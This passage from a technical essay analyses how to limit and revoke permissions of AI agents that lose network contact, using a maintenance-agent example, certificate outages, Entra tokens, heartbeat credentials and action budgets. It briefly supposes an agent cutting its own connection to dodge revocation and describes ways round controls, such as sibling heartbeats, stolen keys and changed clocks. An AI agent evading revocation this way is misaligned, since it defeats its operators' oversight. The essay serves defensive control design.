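The company can estimate L from wages and delayed jobs, but r is harder to estimate. It should count only revocations that would have prevented harm, not passes it cancelled because a job finished early, and a company with new agents has almost no history. If the true rate is ten times higher than the estimate, the limit for the switch falls to 12 minutes, and if it is ten times lower, the limit rises to 20 hours. Over the same range, the limit for the records stays between 40 and 4,000 hours, which is always longer than the absence. An error of this size in r could therefore change the decision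 about the switch but not the one about the records.

### When silence is evidence of trouble

The formula treats the loss of contact and the revocation as unrelated. This is reasonable when a steel-walled basement blocks the signal, but a thief may switch on airplane mode to keep the agent working. An employee about to lose access could do the same, and so could the agent itself if it can change the tablet's network settings.

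Suppose that one silence in 5,000 begins because such a person or agent has cut the connection. The chance that the agent is compromised is then 0.0002 as soon as contact is lost, and the expected damage from the switch is $200 an hour. That equals the loss from stopping, so the limit for the switch falls from 2 hours to zero. The limit for the records falls only from 400 hours to 398.

One in 5,000 is a very low threshold. A tablet that loses contact once every working day takes about 20 years to do so 5,000 times, so one theft per tablet in 20 years is enough to remove the case for carrying on with the switch.

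The company can't measure this share once and base the rule on it, because the rule affects how people behave. If agents carry on without contact, a thief has a reason to cut the connection. Stopping at once removes that reason but gives one to a saboteur who wants to halt the work. For a permission like the switch, the company should assume that someone will try to exploit whichever rule it chooses.

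The agent can still treat announced losses of contact differently from unannounced ones. Before entering the basement, the technician could tell the desk which job comes next and how long it should take, and the desk could issue a switch permission for that job and that time. If the agent lost contact unannounced, it would not have the switch permission. This helps against a thief who takes the tablet from a van at night, but not against one who takes it during an announced job.

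The length of a silence is also evidence of what has happened to the tablet. It is normally out of contact for up to 8 hours, so after two days it is probably lost, broken or stolen. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats the fiftieth hour much like the fifth. A limit of 400 hours for the records is therefore too long, and 12 hours would cover every ordinary absence with some margin.

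### Two outages caused by expired certificates

The formula also covers only one agent at a time. If the authority fails, a strict rule stops every agent at once, and the company may have nobody to do all their work. Mozilla and Google have both accidentally caused stoppages of this kind.

Firefox lets users install add-ons, such as programs that block advertisements or manage tabs. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that Mozilla signs every add-on so that Firefox can reject malicious ones. Nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on one certificate, which expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May 2019. Firefox then refused to load them.

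The failure spread gradually because each copy of Firefox checked its add-ons about once every 24 hours, at different times for different users. Mozilla used this delay to send out a change that suspended the checks. Firefox then temporarily failed open instead of closed, which protected users whose add-ons were still working.

Mozilla's repair was to issue a new certificate with the same name and public key as the old one, so that existing signatures would work again. The key needed to sign it was in a device that Mozilla kept offline for security, and an engineer had to drive to it. Mozilla began sending out the repair in less than nine hours, and most users received it 6 to 12 hours later. The first repair did not reach Firefox on Android, users who had turned off the channel that carried it, or people on certain company networks. Some users lost data stored by their add-ons.

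Mozilla knew that the certificate would expire. It had already generated a replacement and planned to deploy it, according to *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019). But staff misunderstood whether Firefox checked that certificate's expiry date. According to Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019), part of the confusion came from an earlier incident in which Mozilla had turned off checks on a different kind of certificate. Its test plan did not cover how Firefox would behave on a future date. A company can look for the same fault in its agents by setting a test tablet's clock past the limit.

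In March 2025, Google's second-generation Chromecast and Chromecast Audio, which play video or sound sent from a phone, stopped working. CyberInsider attributed the failure to an expired security certificate. According to TweakTown's *Google responds to global Chromecast outage with 'don't do this' warning*, apps use the certificate to confirm that Google made the device, and after 9 March they rejected it as "untrusted".

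Google (2025) posted updates on its support forum. It identified the cause on 11 March, began sending out a fix on 13 March and declared the disruption over on 17 March. Many owners had already tried a factory reset, which erases a device's settings, and then couldn't set the device up again. The fix didn't reach all of them until 20 March. Some owners on the forum got through setup by changing the date on their phones to before 9 March, although at least one still couldn't play anything. Users might get around any limit that relies on a clock they can change in the same way.

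Neither Google nor Mozilla had decided to revoke anything, so every stoppage was a mistake. Both companies could repair most devices over the internet, but Google told owners that a Chromecast had to be connected to receive the fix. After the same mistake, an agent in a basement with no connection would stay stopped for longer.

### Old passwords and old roles

Failing open has caused problems that are harder to see. In 2025 the security researcher Daniel Wade reported that Windows accepts old passwords through Remote Desktop, a feature for using a computer from another machine. According to heise online's *Windows log-in possible via RDP with revoked passwords*, when someone first logs in with a Microsoft or Azure account, Windows checks the password online and stores protected login data on the computer. It then checks later passwords against this local copy, without contacting Microsoft's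 servers. If the owner changes a stolen password online, the thief can still use the old one. In some cases only the old password works.

Microsoft told Wade that this was a deliberate design and not a vulnerability. TechRadar's *Microsoft RDP apparently lets you log in with expired passwords* reports that Microsoft wanted at least one account to always be able to log in "no matter how long a system has been offline". When another researcher reported the behaviour in 2023, Microsoft considered changing the code but decided that this could break features that many applications use. After Wade's report, it added a warning to its documentation.

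Microsoft's reason makes sense for a computer that is offline, since its owner might otherwise be locked out permanently, but it doesn't explain why Windows should skip the online check when Microsoft's servers are available. An older Windows feature for company networks handles this better. According to Microsoft's *Cached domain logon information*, Windows uses stored login data if it can't reach the company's login server, and notifies the user that it has done so. Administrators can also turn off stored logins.

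When the main service fails at Entra ID, which many organisations use to manage logins, a backup system renews existing sessions but doesn't start new ones. Microsoft has used this backup since 2021 to keep people working during outages. According to Microsoft, more than 90% of Entra logins renew an existing session, so refusing all logins during an outage would mostly block people whom the service had recently approved.

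According to Microsoft, the backup accepts a user only if they have logged in to the same application from the same device within the last three days. It refuses anyone if it already has a record that their access was revoked. However, it can't look up a user's current role, so by default it uses the role recorded at the last login. An administrator who has since lost that role could keep its access during an outage. The backup also can't check certificates against a fresh revocation list, so Microsoft advises organisations to revoke the session itself.

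Organisations can turn off these *resilience defaults* for particular policies, but this can block far more people than intended. Microsoft gives the example of a policy that requires administrators to pass an extra login check. During an outage, the backup can't determine who is an administrator, so with the defaults off it blocks everyone who tries to use the application, including people the policy doesn't cover. Organisations also can't test this in advance, because Microsoft offers no way to simulate the backup's decisions.

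The backup also affects agents, because Microsoft extends it to programs that use "managed identities", which Azure creates and manages, but not to those registered as ordinary "service principals". Two agents from the same company could therefore behave differently in the same outage, depending on how they were registered.

### A limit on staleness

Entra's three-day limit is a *maximum staleness*, an age after which a verifier stops relying on old information. The verifier fails open until its information reaches that age, then fails closed.

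In Ratify, the verifier keeps a signed list of revoked credentials and fetches a new copy at short intervals. If a fetch fails, it continues to accept credentials that aren't on the old list, but marks its answers as "degraded". Once the list passes its maximum staleness, it refuses them all. Ratify recommends these intervals:

| Use | Fetch a new list every | Refuse after |
|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |
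| Meetings and online services | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Robots and offline devices | 5 minutes | 1 hour |

A brief network fault then does no harm, and the authority knows the longest a revocation can go unnoticed. A longer break still leaves the agent idle for as long as any other rule with the same limit would.

The switch controller can't fetch the list, so the tablet would have to deliver it, and a thief could withhold a newer one. Ratify's lists include a signed issue date and expiry date, so the controller could at least refuse a list that was too old.

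One hour is a reasonable limit for the switch, given the formula's result of two hours and the risk of theft. It is far too short for reading records, which the agent could continue all day under the formula. The company therefore needs a separate limit for each permission.

### Giving up the dangerous permissions first

The maintenance agent could lose its permissions in stages:

| Time since last contact | Switch | Work orders | Equipment records |
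|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | Operate | Write | Read |
| 1 to 12 hours | Refuse new operations | Write, for the server to check later | Read |
| More than 12 hours | Refuse new operations | Stop | Stop |

This schedule lets the agent do most of its useful work while preventing most of the possible damage. The switch needs a separate credential that can expire before the others. Only the limit on the switch would stop a thief, because the tablet's own software enforces the other limits.

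An agent's permissions after losing contact can also depend on who chose the action. Entra's backup continues existing sessions but starts no new ones. The US military once had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that a person has selected. If an uncrewed vehicle carrying such a weapon lost communications, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09, allowed the weapon to attack only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen.

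The 2012 rule allowed a weapon it would otherwise ban if senior officials approved it before development and again before use.

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) replaced the 2012 directive and dropped its sentence about lost communications. Some of that sentence's effect remains, because a semi-autonomous weapon avoids the senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, interprets this as requiring a review for any weapon with an autonomous mode. A weapon designed to start choosing its own targets when it lost contact would presumably need that review.

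The 2023 directive also requires weapons to complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. A weapon that can't do this must end the attack or get further input from its operator, so a weapon without communications has to end the attack. The limit on area is new, and Scharre concludes that the department can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. These limits are useful for a disconnected machine because it can apply them without receiving a message, as long as it knows the time and its position.

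However, the directive doesn't always favour stopping. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure, but adds that reducing failures does not mean "never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that never engaging may be right for weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. In terms of the formula, the two sides disagree about how large D is for these weapons and whether any L could justify the risk.

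Under a rule like the one from 2012, the maintenance agent could, after losing contact, carry out only the switch operations that the desk had approved individually before the tablet left. A thief would be limited to the same operations, though even one of these could be dangerous at the wrong moment.

### A safe state prepared in advance

A drone that loses its radio link can't simply stop, because it would fall. Designers therefore prepare a *safe state*, a condition the machine can reach and hold without further instructions. Many drones return to their take-off point, while others hover or land. European Union product rules from 2019 require several classes of drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link. If that fails, the drone must end its flight in a way that reduces the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft.

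The US aviation regulator has proposed rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, where a lost link is harder to deal with. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, the draft went to the White House for review in July 2026.

Flying home is a good safe state for a drone because it often restores contact. The operator sets the route before take-off, so the drone can follow it without a new message. But anyone who can jam the link can choose when the drone turns back. If the rule were to land at once, an attacker could wait to jam the link until the drone was above a place where it would be easy to steal. The safe state must therefore be acceptable at every point of the journey.

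For the maintenance agent, a safe state could be simple. The tablet would save its unfinished work, stop sending switch commands, and display a message asking the technician to bring it back into range. Ordinary software should do this, not the model, because the model may be what has gone wrong.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

Suppose the agent has switched off a drainage pump so that the technician can repair it. The agent's permission to use the switch expires during the repair. If nobody turns the pump back on, the site floods, which costs $50,000 an hour. With L at $50,000 and the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives a limit of 500 hours instead of 2.

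The agent needn't keep full control of the switch for three weeks, because the large loss comes only from being unable to restart the pump. The company can give restarting its own permission with a later expiry date, and let the permission to start new operations end on time. The agent should also not begin an operation that it can't finish before its permission runs out. If switching off the pump, repairing it and restarting it takes 40 minutes, the agent shouldn't start with 20 minutes left.

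A thief might try to get around the limit by claiming to be finishing an operation. The controller can check this claim because it carried out the command that turned the pump off. It should accept a late command only if that command reverses an operation the controller has recorded as unfinished.

An automatic restart would be worse than a flood if the technician's hands were still in the pump. The controller can't detect this unless it has a sensor or a lock that the technician can set. In this case the safest rule is to leave the power off and let the technician restart the pump by hand at the controller.

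A person at the site can make this decision without any network. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 similarly exempted some defensive weapons from senior review only if they defended a crewed base or vehicle, which Scharre notes kept people close enough to shut a faulty weapon down by hand. The 2023 version dropped that condition for some of these weapons. If the company sends the maintenance agent to a site without a technician, nobody there will be able to stop the agent or restart the pump, so that site will need a different safe state.

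## How far do short-lived credentials solve the problem?

Once the company has chosen a time limit for each permission, the usual way to enforce it is to put an expiry date in the credential. This works even at a controller that receives messages only from the tablet. A *lease* is a permission that ends at a set time unless its holder renews it. The authority revokes a lease by refusing the next renewal, so no message has to reach the agent or the verifier.

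### Waiting out a silent holder

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) developed the idea for shared files. Workstations kept local copies of files from a central server, and a copy went out of date whenever somebody changed the original. The server therefore gave each copy a lease, which might last 10 seconds, for example. During the lease, the workstation could read its copy without contacting the server, and the server would not change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation didn't reply, the server waited for the lease to end before making the change.

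The server cannot determine whether an unresponsive workstation has crashed or is still reading the old copy, but after 10 seconds the difference does not matter. The operations desk can use a lease on the switch in the same way. If the tablet's lease ends at 09:00, the desk can hand the switch to another agent just after that, even if it has heard nothing from the tablet, whereas a lease that ends at 16:00 would make the desk wait until then.

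This also works for an authority that has lost its own records. A file server that restarts after a crash must honour leases it can no longer list. In Gray and Cheriton's simplest solution, the server keeps a record of the longest lease term it has granted and, after restarting, waits that long before allowing any changes. Similarly, a company that lost its register of credentials could stop renewing them and wait for the longest-lived one to expire.

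Leases depend on accurate clocks. If a workstation's clock runs slow, or the server's runs fast, the workstation may go on using a lease after it has expired by the server's clock. The opposite errors only end leases early. For the switch, the controller's clock is the important one, and if it runs slow, every credential lasts longer than intended.

Gray and Cheriton found that short leases add little server traffic. In their model, based on measurements of a working file system, a 10-second lease removed 90% of the messages needed to keep copies up to date, and total server traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. But the workstations in that system could nearly always reach the server to renew. An agent that is out of range for eight hours can't, so making its lease an hour shorter takes away an hour of work.

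### Who renews, and what if the issuer fails?

Most cloud services use access tokens, which work like leases. According to Microsoft, an Entra ID access token lasts one hour by default. The program using it then requests a new one from Entra, which can refuse if an administrator has disabled the account or changed the rules. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains that Entra usually applies its access rules only when it issues a token, so a later change has no effect until the next renewal.

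Programs running on servers often prove their identity with a *workload certificate* instead. SPIRE, a system that issues these certificates automatically, typically makes them valid for one hour, according to Deochake. As with the six-day website certificates, the authority revokes one by letting it expire.

The program that holds the credential must renew it, usually through a standard software library. Microsoft's library normally first tries to renew a token halfway through its life. For a 24-hour token, that is after 12 hours, so if Entra is down then, the program has another 12 hours to keep trying.

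With halfway renewal, each agent has between half a lifetime and a full lifetime left when an outage begins. This gives the following figures for agents that are normally online:

| Credential lifetime | Renewals per agent per day | First agents stop after an outage of | All agents stop after | Longest exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 576 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
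| 1 hour | 48 | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 2 | 12 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

A credential that expires after five minutes gives a thief little time to use it, but a five-minute fault at the issuer then stops every agent in the company. Microsoft experimented with shorter token lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable "without eliminating risks".

A thief may also be able to renew stolen access. Programs get new access tokens by presenting a longer-lived *refresh token*, and anyone who copies the refresh token can keep requesting more. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) describes a Microsoft feature that ties refresh tokens to one device. This prevents a thief from using a copied token elsewhere, but someone who took the whole tablet could still renew its access.

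### Long tokens with pushed revocations

Microsoft found short-lived tokens unsatisfactory, so it made them last longer and added *Continuous Access Evaluation*, a way to cancel them early. A service such as Exchange Online, which handles email, subscribes to certain events from Entra, including an administrator disabling an account, a user changing a password, and Entra detecting that a thief may be using the account.

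Suppose an administrator revokes a user's sessions. Entra sends an event to the email service, which checks for it the next time the user's program presents a token. The service refuses the token, although it hasn't expired, and tells the program to get a new one from Entra. Entra repeats its checks and asks the user to log in. The program has to be written to handle this reply. Older programs treat an unexpired token as valid and keep presenting it.

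According to Microsoft, these events allow it to issue tokens that last up to 28 hours, compared with the usual 60 to 90 minutes. Office 365 for IT Pros cautions that extended lifetimes "aren't necessarily good". If a thief copies an access token and nobody notices, for instance, no event occurs, and the thief could use the token for up to 28 hours.

Microsoft aims to act on the events almost immediately but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Changes to access rules or group memberships can take a day to take effect, although Microsoft has cut this to two hours for some rule changes. An administrator who can't wait can revoke the user's sessions. If an administrator disables an account by mistake and then restores it, Exchange typically takes 35 to 40 minutes to recognise the change.

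Microsoft's system follows the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, one of the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals standards. These standards let login systems and services from different companies exchange security events.

The Andrew file system, which Gray and Cheriton discuss, made a similar choice in the 1980s. Its leases effectively never expired, and the server notified workstations when a file changed. If the server couldn't reach a workstation, it changed the file anyway, and the workstation might use the old copy until its next routine check, up to ten minutes later. With Continuous Access Evaluation, a service that misses an event may accept the old token for the rest of the token's 28-hour lifetime. The stranded gateways in Liu, Yu and Zhang's experiment show what can happen during that time.

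Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often events are lost. Suppose an event that arrives takes 15 minutes, a lost event leaves a token usable for 28 hours, and the alternative is a one-hour token with no events. The long tokens then have a shorter average exposure window if fewer than about one event in 37 is lost. A cloud service with a permanent connection should easily stay below that rate. The switch controller would miss every event because it has no connection to receive them.

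The company could therefore use long tokens and pushed events for work orders, which its own server checks, but not for the switch.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

A credential that lasts a day can still become useless within seconds if the verifier also requires recent proof that another party still endorses it. In Deochake's Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, this proof comes from the agent's *parent*, the agent that created it and gave it permissions.

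Each parent has a private key that proves its identity. From this it computes a second key pair, used only to sign heartbeats, and a secret for creating its children's keys:

child's private key = Derive(parent's secret, child's name)

The method comes from Bitcoin wallets, which compute many keys from one. The parent can recompute a child's key, but the child can't work out the parent's. The child's credential also contains a *binding*, which ties it to that parent:

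binding = Hash(parent's heartbeat public key, child's name)

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and nobody can practically find other data with the same one.

The parent divides time into numbered intervals of length Δh. In each interval it signs a hash of its heartbeat public key and the interval's number, and sends the result to its children. The whole heartbeat is about 168 bytes.

When a child wants to do something, the verifier sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with the latest heartbeat and returns both signatures with its credential. The verifier then makes four checks:

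1. The heartbeat is no older than the maximum age, Wmax, by the verifier's own clock.
2. The parent's heartbeat key signed it.
3. The binding in the credential matches this parent and this child.
4. The child's own key signed the random number and the heartbeat.

The verifier needs only its clock and a copy of the parent's heartbeat public key, which it must have stored before losing contact. A thief who records an exchange can't reuse it, because each exchange uses a new random number.

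To revoke its children, the parent stops sending heartbeats. Their access then ends within a time W:

W ≤ Wmax + Δh + ε

Here ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the verifier's. Deochake recommends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and uses a maximum age of 30 seconds, which gives a maximum of 40 seconds if the clocks agree. For example, a heartbeat sent at 12:00:00 carries the number of the interval that ends at 12:00:10. The verifier accepts it during that interval and the next three, until 12:00:40. If the operator shuts down the parent immediately after that heartbeat, the children have almost 40 seconds left. If the shutdown comes just before the next heartbeat is due, they have about 30 seconds.

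### What the tests found

Deochake measured a longest exposure window of 39.2 seconds with the recommended settings, and 7.8 seconds with a heartbeat every 2 seconds and a limit of 8 seconds. In one test with three levels of agents, the lowest agent kept its access for 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8-second limit. Deochake counts this as a pass, and the excess may only be a delay in the test program.

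In the experiment with five workers, the workers made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds with one-hour tokens. With heartbeats and a 20-second limit, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. They made about four calls a second in both runs, so under the recommended 40-second limit they could have made about 160, nearly as many as the 175. But they would then have had to stop, whereas one-hour tokens would have allowed about 14,000 calls before they expired.

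Deochake also built a hierarchy of 49 agents, with one root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After the root stopped, all 48 others lost access within 16 seconds, again under a 20-second limit. The lowest level took no longer than the others, so in this test the delays didn't add up from one level to the next.

The checks take little time. A fast version completed the whole process in 0.26 milliseconds, and on five realistic tasks the heartbeats added 0.71% to the total time.

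Lost heartbeats can stop honest agents. Deochake simulated 100 children on an unreliable network and found that verifiers wrongly refused 0.15% of requests when the network lost 10% of heartbeats, and 1.24% when it lost 30%. At the 10% rate, the chance of losing four heartbeats in a row is only 0.01%. Most of the other refusals probably came from children that lost their first heartbeat and had no earlier one to use, which would account for about 0.11% of requests. If so, parents could prevent most of these refusals by giving each child a heartbeat when they create it.

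Sending each heartbeat by two routes cut wrongful refusals at the 10% rate to 0.01%. Agents can also pass heartbeats to one another, but each must forward them to enough others. About 11% of agents were unreachable when each agent forwarded to three others, but all received heartbeats when each forwarded to five.

These simulations mostly treat each lost heartbeat as independent of the others, but losses can share a cause. A steel-walled basement, for example, blocks every heartbeat for hours, and a second route through the same wall won't help.

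A slow clock on the verifier lengthens the exposure window by the size of the error. The window grew from 40 to 50 seconds when the clock was 10 seconds slow, and to 70 seconds when it was 30 seconds slow. A clock more than 30 seconds fast makes every heartbeat look too old, so honest agents lose access too. Deochake estimates that an ordinary uncorrected quartz clock drifts by 1.7 seconds a day, so an isolated controller could be 30 seconds out in less than three weeks. A 30-second error would change a one-hour lease by less than 1%.

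### How much better than a short token?

Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth tokens, which is the ratio of two lifetimes that the designer chose, 3,600 seconds and 40 seconds. The improvement over a five-minute certificate is 7.5-fold, and a token valid for 40 seconds would match the heartbeats. Deochake also reports a 295-fold improvement in a test with a child agent's stolen key, but the thief lost access after 13.2 seconds, which makes the improvement 273-fold.

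The advantage of heartbeats over 40-second tokens is that renewal takes less work. If 1,000 agents each renewed a token every 10 seconds, the issuer would have to produce 100 tokens a second. A parent signs one heartbeat every 10 seconds, however many children it has, and any channel can carry it.

Deochake says that heartbeats work offline and short-lived certificates don't, because an authority has to renew the certificates. But a child agent depends just as much on its parent for the next heartbeat, so it has to stay in contact with another party under either scheme. Heartbeats work offline only in the sense that a verifier can check them without a connection, which is also true of short-lived certificates.

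Sharing one heartbeat among all the children also makes it hard to revoke only one of them. In Deochake's method, the parent stops sending heartbeats to that child. But the heartbeat doesn't name its recipient, so the excluded child can use a copy from a sibling, and agents that pass heartbeats to one another will supply one automatically. The parent could instead sign a separate heartbeat for each child. At Deochake's measured speed, signing for 1,000 children would take about 52 milliseconds every 10 seconds. However, a relay could no longer send everyone the same message.

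In the stolen-key test, the thief and the real child both had access while the parent was running. A thief who stops getting new heartbeats loses access within seconds. But the surest way to remove one who can keep getting them is to stop the parent, which also stops all its other children.

### Who can stop the parent?

The guarantee begins when the parent stops sending heartbeats. If the operator decides to shut down a parent but can't reach it, the parent keeps sending them and its children keep their access. Deochake's partition test cut off a child from its parent, so it doesn't cover this case. In a hierarchy, a verifier can also check the heartbeats from each higher level, and a parent cut off from its own parent would soon fail that check. The agent or server at the top has nothing above it, so the operator must always be able to reach it.

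For the maintenance agent, the result depends on where the parent runs. If it runs on a server at the operations desk, the tablet loses access to the switch about 40 seconds after going out of range. If it runs on the tablet, heartbeats continue in the basement and the desk can't stop them. The only limit is then the lifetime of the underlying credential, which Deochake suggests setting to 24 hours.

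A stolen heartbeat key causes the same problem, because the thief can produce valid heartbeats indefinitely. Deochake acknowledges that the scheme can't revoke this key offline. The authority has to tell every verifier to stop trusting the key, and an isolated controller won't get the message. Deochake recommends keeping the key in a secure chip that signs heartbeats but never reveals the key. This makes the key harder to steal, but someone who takes the device may still be able to make the chip sign.

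For planned disconnections, the parent can sign heartbeats in advance. The tablet would need 2,880 of them for eight hours, which would take up less than half a megabyte. But together they would amount to an eight-hour lease, so if the desk revoked the permission just after the tablet left, the tablet could keep using the switch until the last heartbeat expired. Deochake advises limiting such a supply to a small multiple of the maximum age. At the recommended settings, that means a limit of a few minutes, which is far too short for the basement.

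Heartbeats are therefore most useful for agents that are normally online and work in large groups, such as coding agents in a data centre. They let one parent cut off thousands of children quickly, even if the verifiers cannot reach the central authority.

### Heartbeats between cars

Designers of communication systems for cars faced a similar problem earlier. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a US system in which cars broadcast their position and speed up to ten times a second, so that other cars can warn their drivers of a collision. Each car signs its messages, and every nearby car is a verifier. A faulty or malicious car could cause false warnings, so the authority must be able to revoke its certificates, but cars spend long periods parked or out of coverage.

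*Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) proposes heartbeats sent by the revocation authority itself. Each heartbeat carries the time and a list of certificates to revoke. A tamper-resistant chip in every car signs the car's messages, and deletes or disables its keys if it finds one of its certificates on the list.

A malicious owner can keep using a revoked chip by blocking its heartbeats, but only for a limited time. The chip has no clock of its own and takes the time from heartbeats, so without them its time stops advancing. It puts that time on every message it signs, and other cars reject messages older than a set age, Tv. If the owner blocks every heartbeat after the revocation, the chip's messages become too old after Tv. The other cars' clocks may be up to Tv behind, so the longest exposure window is 2Tv. Scopelliti and colleagues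 proved this limit with Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols.

If the chip later receives a message timestamped more than Tv ahead of its own clock, it revokes itself. The authority can therefore remove each entry from the list after Tv, which keeps the list short. But an honest car that has been out of coverage for too long also loses its keys and needs the authority to restore them.

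This solves the problem of the parent on the tablet, because the heartbeats would come from the operations desk. It also lets the desk revoke one agent without stopping others. But the calculation assumes that honest receivers also receive the heartbeats. The switch controller can't, so it would need a clock that keeps running without them, and the agent in the basement would still lose access to the switch after a short time.

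### Certificates that wait for a code

Cars also need many certificates, because anybody with a few radio receivers could track a car that always used the same one. The US design therefore lets cars change certificates about every five minutes. At full scale, the system would issue about 300 billion certificates a year for 300 million vehicles. The authority publishes lists of revoked certificates and refuses to give revoked cars new ones. Cars with limited storage may keep only the most important entries, but they must keep at least 10,000.

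*IFAL*, by Verheul, Hicks and Garcia, proposes loading a car with years of certificates at the factory but leaving them locked. In their test, a five-year supply contained 525,600 certificates, one for every five minutes. It took up 32 to 64 megabytes, and an ordinary computer produced it in about nine seconds.

The authority divides the car's supply of certificates into periods of, for example, 90 days, and sends the car an *activation code* for each period. To sign with a certificate, the car needs both a secret in its chip and a number that it can compute only from that period's code, so it can't use later certificates until their codes arrive. To revoke the car, the authority stops sending codes.

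A code is only 28 characters long, so it fits in a text message, and a mechanic can type it in when servicing the car. Sending certificates as the car needed them would take the equivalent of 308 text messages a day. The data formats of the IEEE 1609.2.1 standard, published by ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, include a related design. It arranges each period's codes in a tree, where values higher up generate the codes below them.

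Activation codes don't shorten the exposure window by themselves. If a car starts sending false messages on the first day of a 90-day period, it can continue for the other 89, and for longer if it already has the next code. Verheul and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and suggest that well-connected cars could also use a small revocation list. But renewal with a code takes so little data that a device can receive it without an internet connection, which makes shorter periods practical.

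### One hour or eight?

With the figures used earlier for the maintenance agent, a sound agent loses $200 for each hour it stands idle. A one-hour lease and an eight-hour lease then compare as follows during an eight-hour absence:

| | One-hour lease | Eight-hour lease |
|---|---|---|
| Work completed if the tablet renews just before leaving | 1 hour, 120 actions | 8 hours, 960 actions |
| Least work completed if the tablet renews at half-life | 30 minutes, 60 actions | 4 hours, 480 actions |
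| Longest exposure window | 1 hour, 120 actions | 8 hours, 960 actions |
| Average loss for the switch | $1,450 | $3,200 |
| Average loss for the records | $1,400 | $16 |

Almost all of the one-hour lease's cost is lost work. With the eight-hour lease, the desk gives up control of the switch for a whole working day. If the desk revoked the lease at 08:01, just after the tablet left, it could not safely give the switch to another agent until the afternoon. For the records, the one-hour lease is a waste because it costs $1,400 in lost work to prevent about $16 of expected damage.

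Renewing the lease at its halfway point doesn't suit this tablet, because it could enter the basement with only four hours left on an eight-hour lease. Doubling the lease to 16 hours would fix this but would also double the longest exposure window. A better solution is to keep the eight-hour lease and renew it every five minutes while the tablet is connected. The agent would then always go offline with at least seven hours and 55 minutes left, and the extra renewals would use few resources.

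Frequent renewal also makes the one-hour lease on the switch more useful, because the agent can count on nearly all of that hour. If a job needs the switch later in the day, the technician has to bring the tablet back into range first.

An activation code could save the technician that trip. The desk could load the tablet with a separate locked switch credential for each hour of the day. When a job needed the switch for longer, the technician could call the desk from a landline at the site and type in the code that unlocks the next hour's credential. The desk would have to verify the caller's identity, since a thief could also call. But each call would let the desk refuse, and the longest exposure window would remain about an hour as long as the desk gave out only one code at a time.

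## Should the limit count time, actions or value?

A one-hour lease on the switch ends after an hour, whether the agent has sent one command or a thousand. If an agent makes v calls per unit of time and its credential has a lifetime of TTL ("time to live"), the number of calls it can make after a revocation is at most

v × TTL

Parakhin calls this product the *velocity vulnerability*. A program that makes 10,000 calls a second under a 60-second credential could make 600,000 unauthorised calls. Cutting the lifetime to six seconds would still allow 60,000, and the issuer would have to renew credentials ten times as often.

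An *action budget* limits a credential to a fixed number of actions, or a fixed total value, after which its holder must renew it. According to Parakhin, the OpenID Foundation has also proposed credentials of this kind.

### Credentials as cached copies

Parakhin's argument for action budgets comes from the design of computer processors. Each core of a processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When one core changes a value, the copies in the other caches are out of date, and the hardware needs a rule for replacing them. In Parakhin's comparison, the credential is the cached copy and the revocation is the change. Four of the hardware rules then have equivalents for permissions:

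- **Immediate notice:** The authority tells every holder as soon as it revokes the permission. An agent can keep acting only while the message is on its way.
- **Check on use:** The agent's software asks the authority at intervals whether the permission still stands.
- **Time limit:** The credential expires, as a lease does.
- **Action budget:** The agent asks for a new credential after n actions, and the authority refuses if it has revoked the permission.

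Notifying an agent immediately and checking its permissions at each use both require a connection after the revocation, so only a time limit or an action budget can restrict an agent that has no connection, such as one in a basement. The comparison with hardware is also weaker for such an agent, because a processor core can't lose contact for eight hours or be stolen.

### What the simulation found

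Parakhin tested the four rules in a simulator that divides time into steps called ticks. Each rule ran ten times in each of three scenarios, for a total of 120 runs.

In the sales scenario, one agent copies customer data at 100 operations per tick, and the authority revokes the agent's credential at the start. A notice takes 5 ticks to arrive, checks are 23 ticks apart, the lease lasts 60 ticks and the budget is 50 operations.

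The payment scenario has ten slower agents in a three-level chain. Each has a 50% chance of acting in any tick, and the revocation comes at tick 100. The lease lasts 120 ticks and the budget is 60.

In the anomaly scenario, an agent speeds up to 12 operations per tick at tick 50, and a monitoring system automatically revokes its permissions. The lease lasts 3,000 ticks and the budget is 100.

| Rule | Most operations after revocation | Sales | Payments | Anomaly |
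|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | v × network delay | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Check on use | v × (network delay + time between checks) | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Time limit | v × TTL | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Action budget | n | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

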